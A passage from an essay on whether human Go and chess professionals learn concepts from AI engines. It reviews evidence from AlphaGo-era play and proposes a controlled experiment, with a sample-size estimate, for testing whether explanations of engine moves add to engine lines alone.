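Players did not improve meaningfully from seeing AlphaGo's moves alone. The gap narrowed only after the open-source programs appeared. The researchers conclude that players learned once they could observe the program's reasoning as well as its actions, and that explainability is therefore important.

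The improvement came after open-source programs were released, but the lines and win probabilities they show don't state the pattern behind a move. The programs also let players analyse their own games, get an immediate evaluation of every move, and check as many positions as they liked. With AlphaGo, players could study only the games DeepMind had released. They also had more time to absorb the new ideas, since the last period lasted 29 months and the middle one 19. Feedback and practice could explain the improvement even if nobody understood why the programs' moves worked.

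The size of the gap alone can't show whether players have learned new patterns, because it shrinks both when a player understands more and when a player copies moves from a screen. In a second part of their paper, Shin, Kim and Kim use the same measure to detect a professional who had secretly used a program during a match. Official tournament games mostly rule out copying, but players in them may still remember a move without understanding it.

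Still, these studies make it likely that professionals have learned something from programs. Their play improved across thousands of games in which they could not consult a program, which is stronger evidence of lasting change than one session of puzzles. A method for explaining value networks has to work better than practice with an engine, since every professional can already get more lines from one.

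### Separating understanding from copying

A stated pattern could add the condition under which a move works. For example, the queen sacrifice in the g5 puzzle depends on the pawn being on h6. A player who knows this can reject the sacrifice in a similar position where the pawn hasn't moved, while a player who remembers only the sacrifice may try it anyway.

Positions that look alike but lack the condition could therefore separate three kinds of learner:

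| What the player learned | New position where the pattern works | Similar position where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The answers to the studied puzzles | No improvement | No improvement |
| To prefer surprising moves | Improvement | Worse than before |
| The pattern and its condition | Improvement | Improvement |

The grandmaster study used only positions of the first kind, so it can't distinguish between the last two rows. Press and Golubev's nearby negatives would be a good source of positions of the second kind.

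An experiment could then teach each player several concepts in different ways, with the same study time for each. For one concept, the player would see positions with the engine's moves and lines. For another, the player would also read a description of the pattern and when it applies. A third concept would come with an equally fluent but wrong description, to check whether any text helps just by making players think longer. As a control, the player would also study random positions of similar difficulty with the engine's lines. Changing which concept is taught by which method from player to player would prevent an easy concept from favouring one method.

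The difference between the first two conditions would measure what the explanation adds to the moves. It may not add anything, since Ai and colleagues' results suggest that a correct but complicated rule may do harm. The random positions would measure how much players improve just by getting used to the engine's style. The players should take the test without any text, and again several weeks later. Each answer should be scored by how much it lowers the win probability, as estimated by a long search.

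Such a study would need more answers than Schut and colleagues collected, but the number is feasible. Suppose players choose a good move 35% of the time after studying only the lines and 50% of the time with an explanation. Researchers would need roughly 170 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Fourteen players with 12 test positions per condition would provide 168, but answers from the same player are related, so a few more players would be safer. Press and Golubev recruited a similar number of titled players.

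An experiment also needs a description of the concept to teach, which is harder to get. The h6 condition explains only one line in one puzzle. Until someone can state what connects a concept's puzzles, an experiment could compare lines with random positions, but it couldn't test what an explanation of the concept adds.
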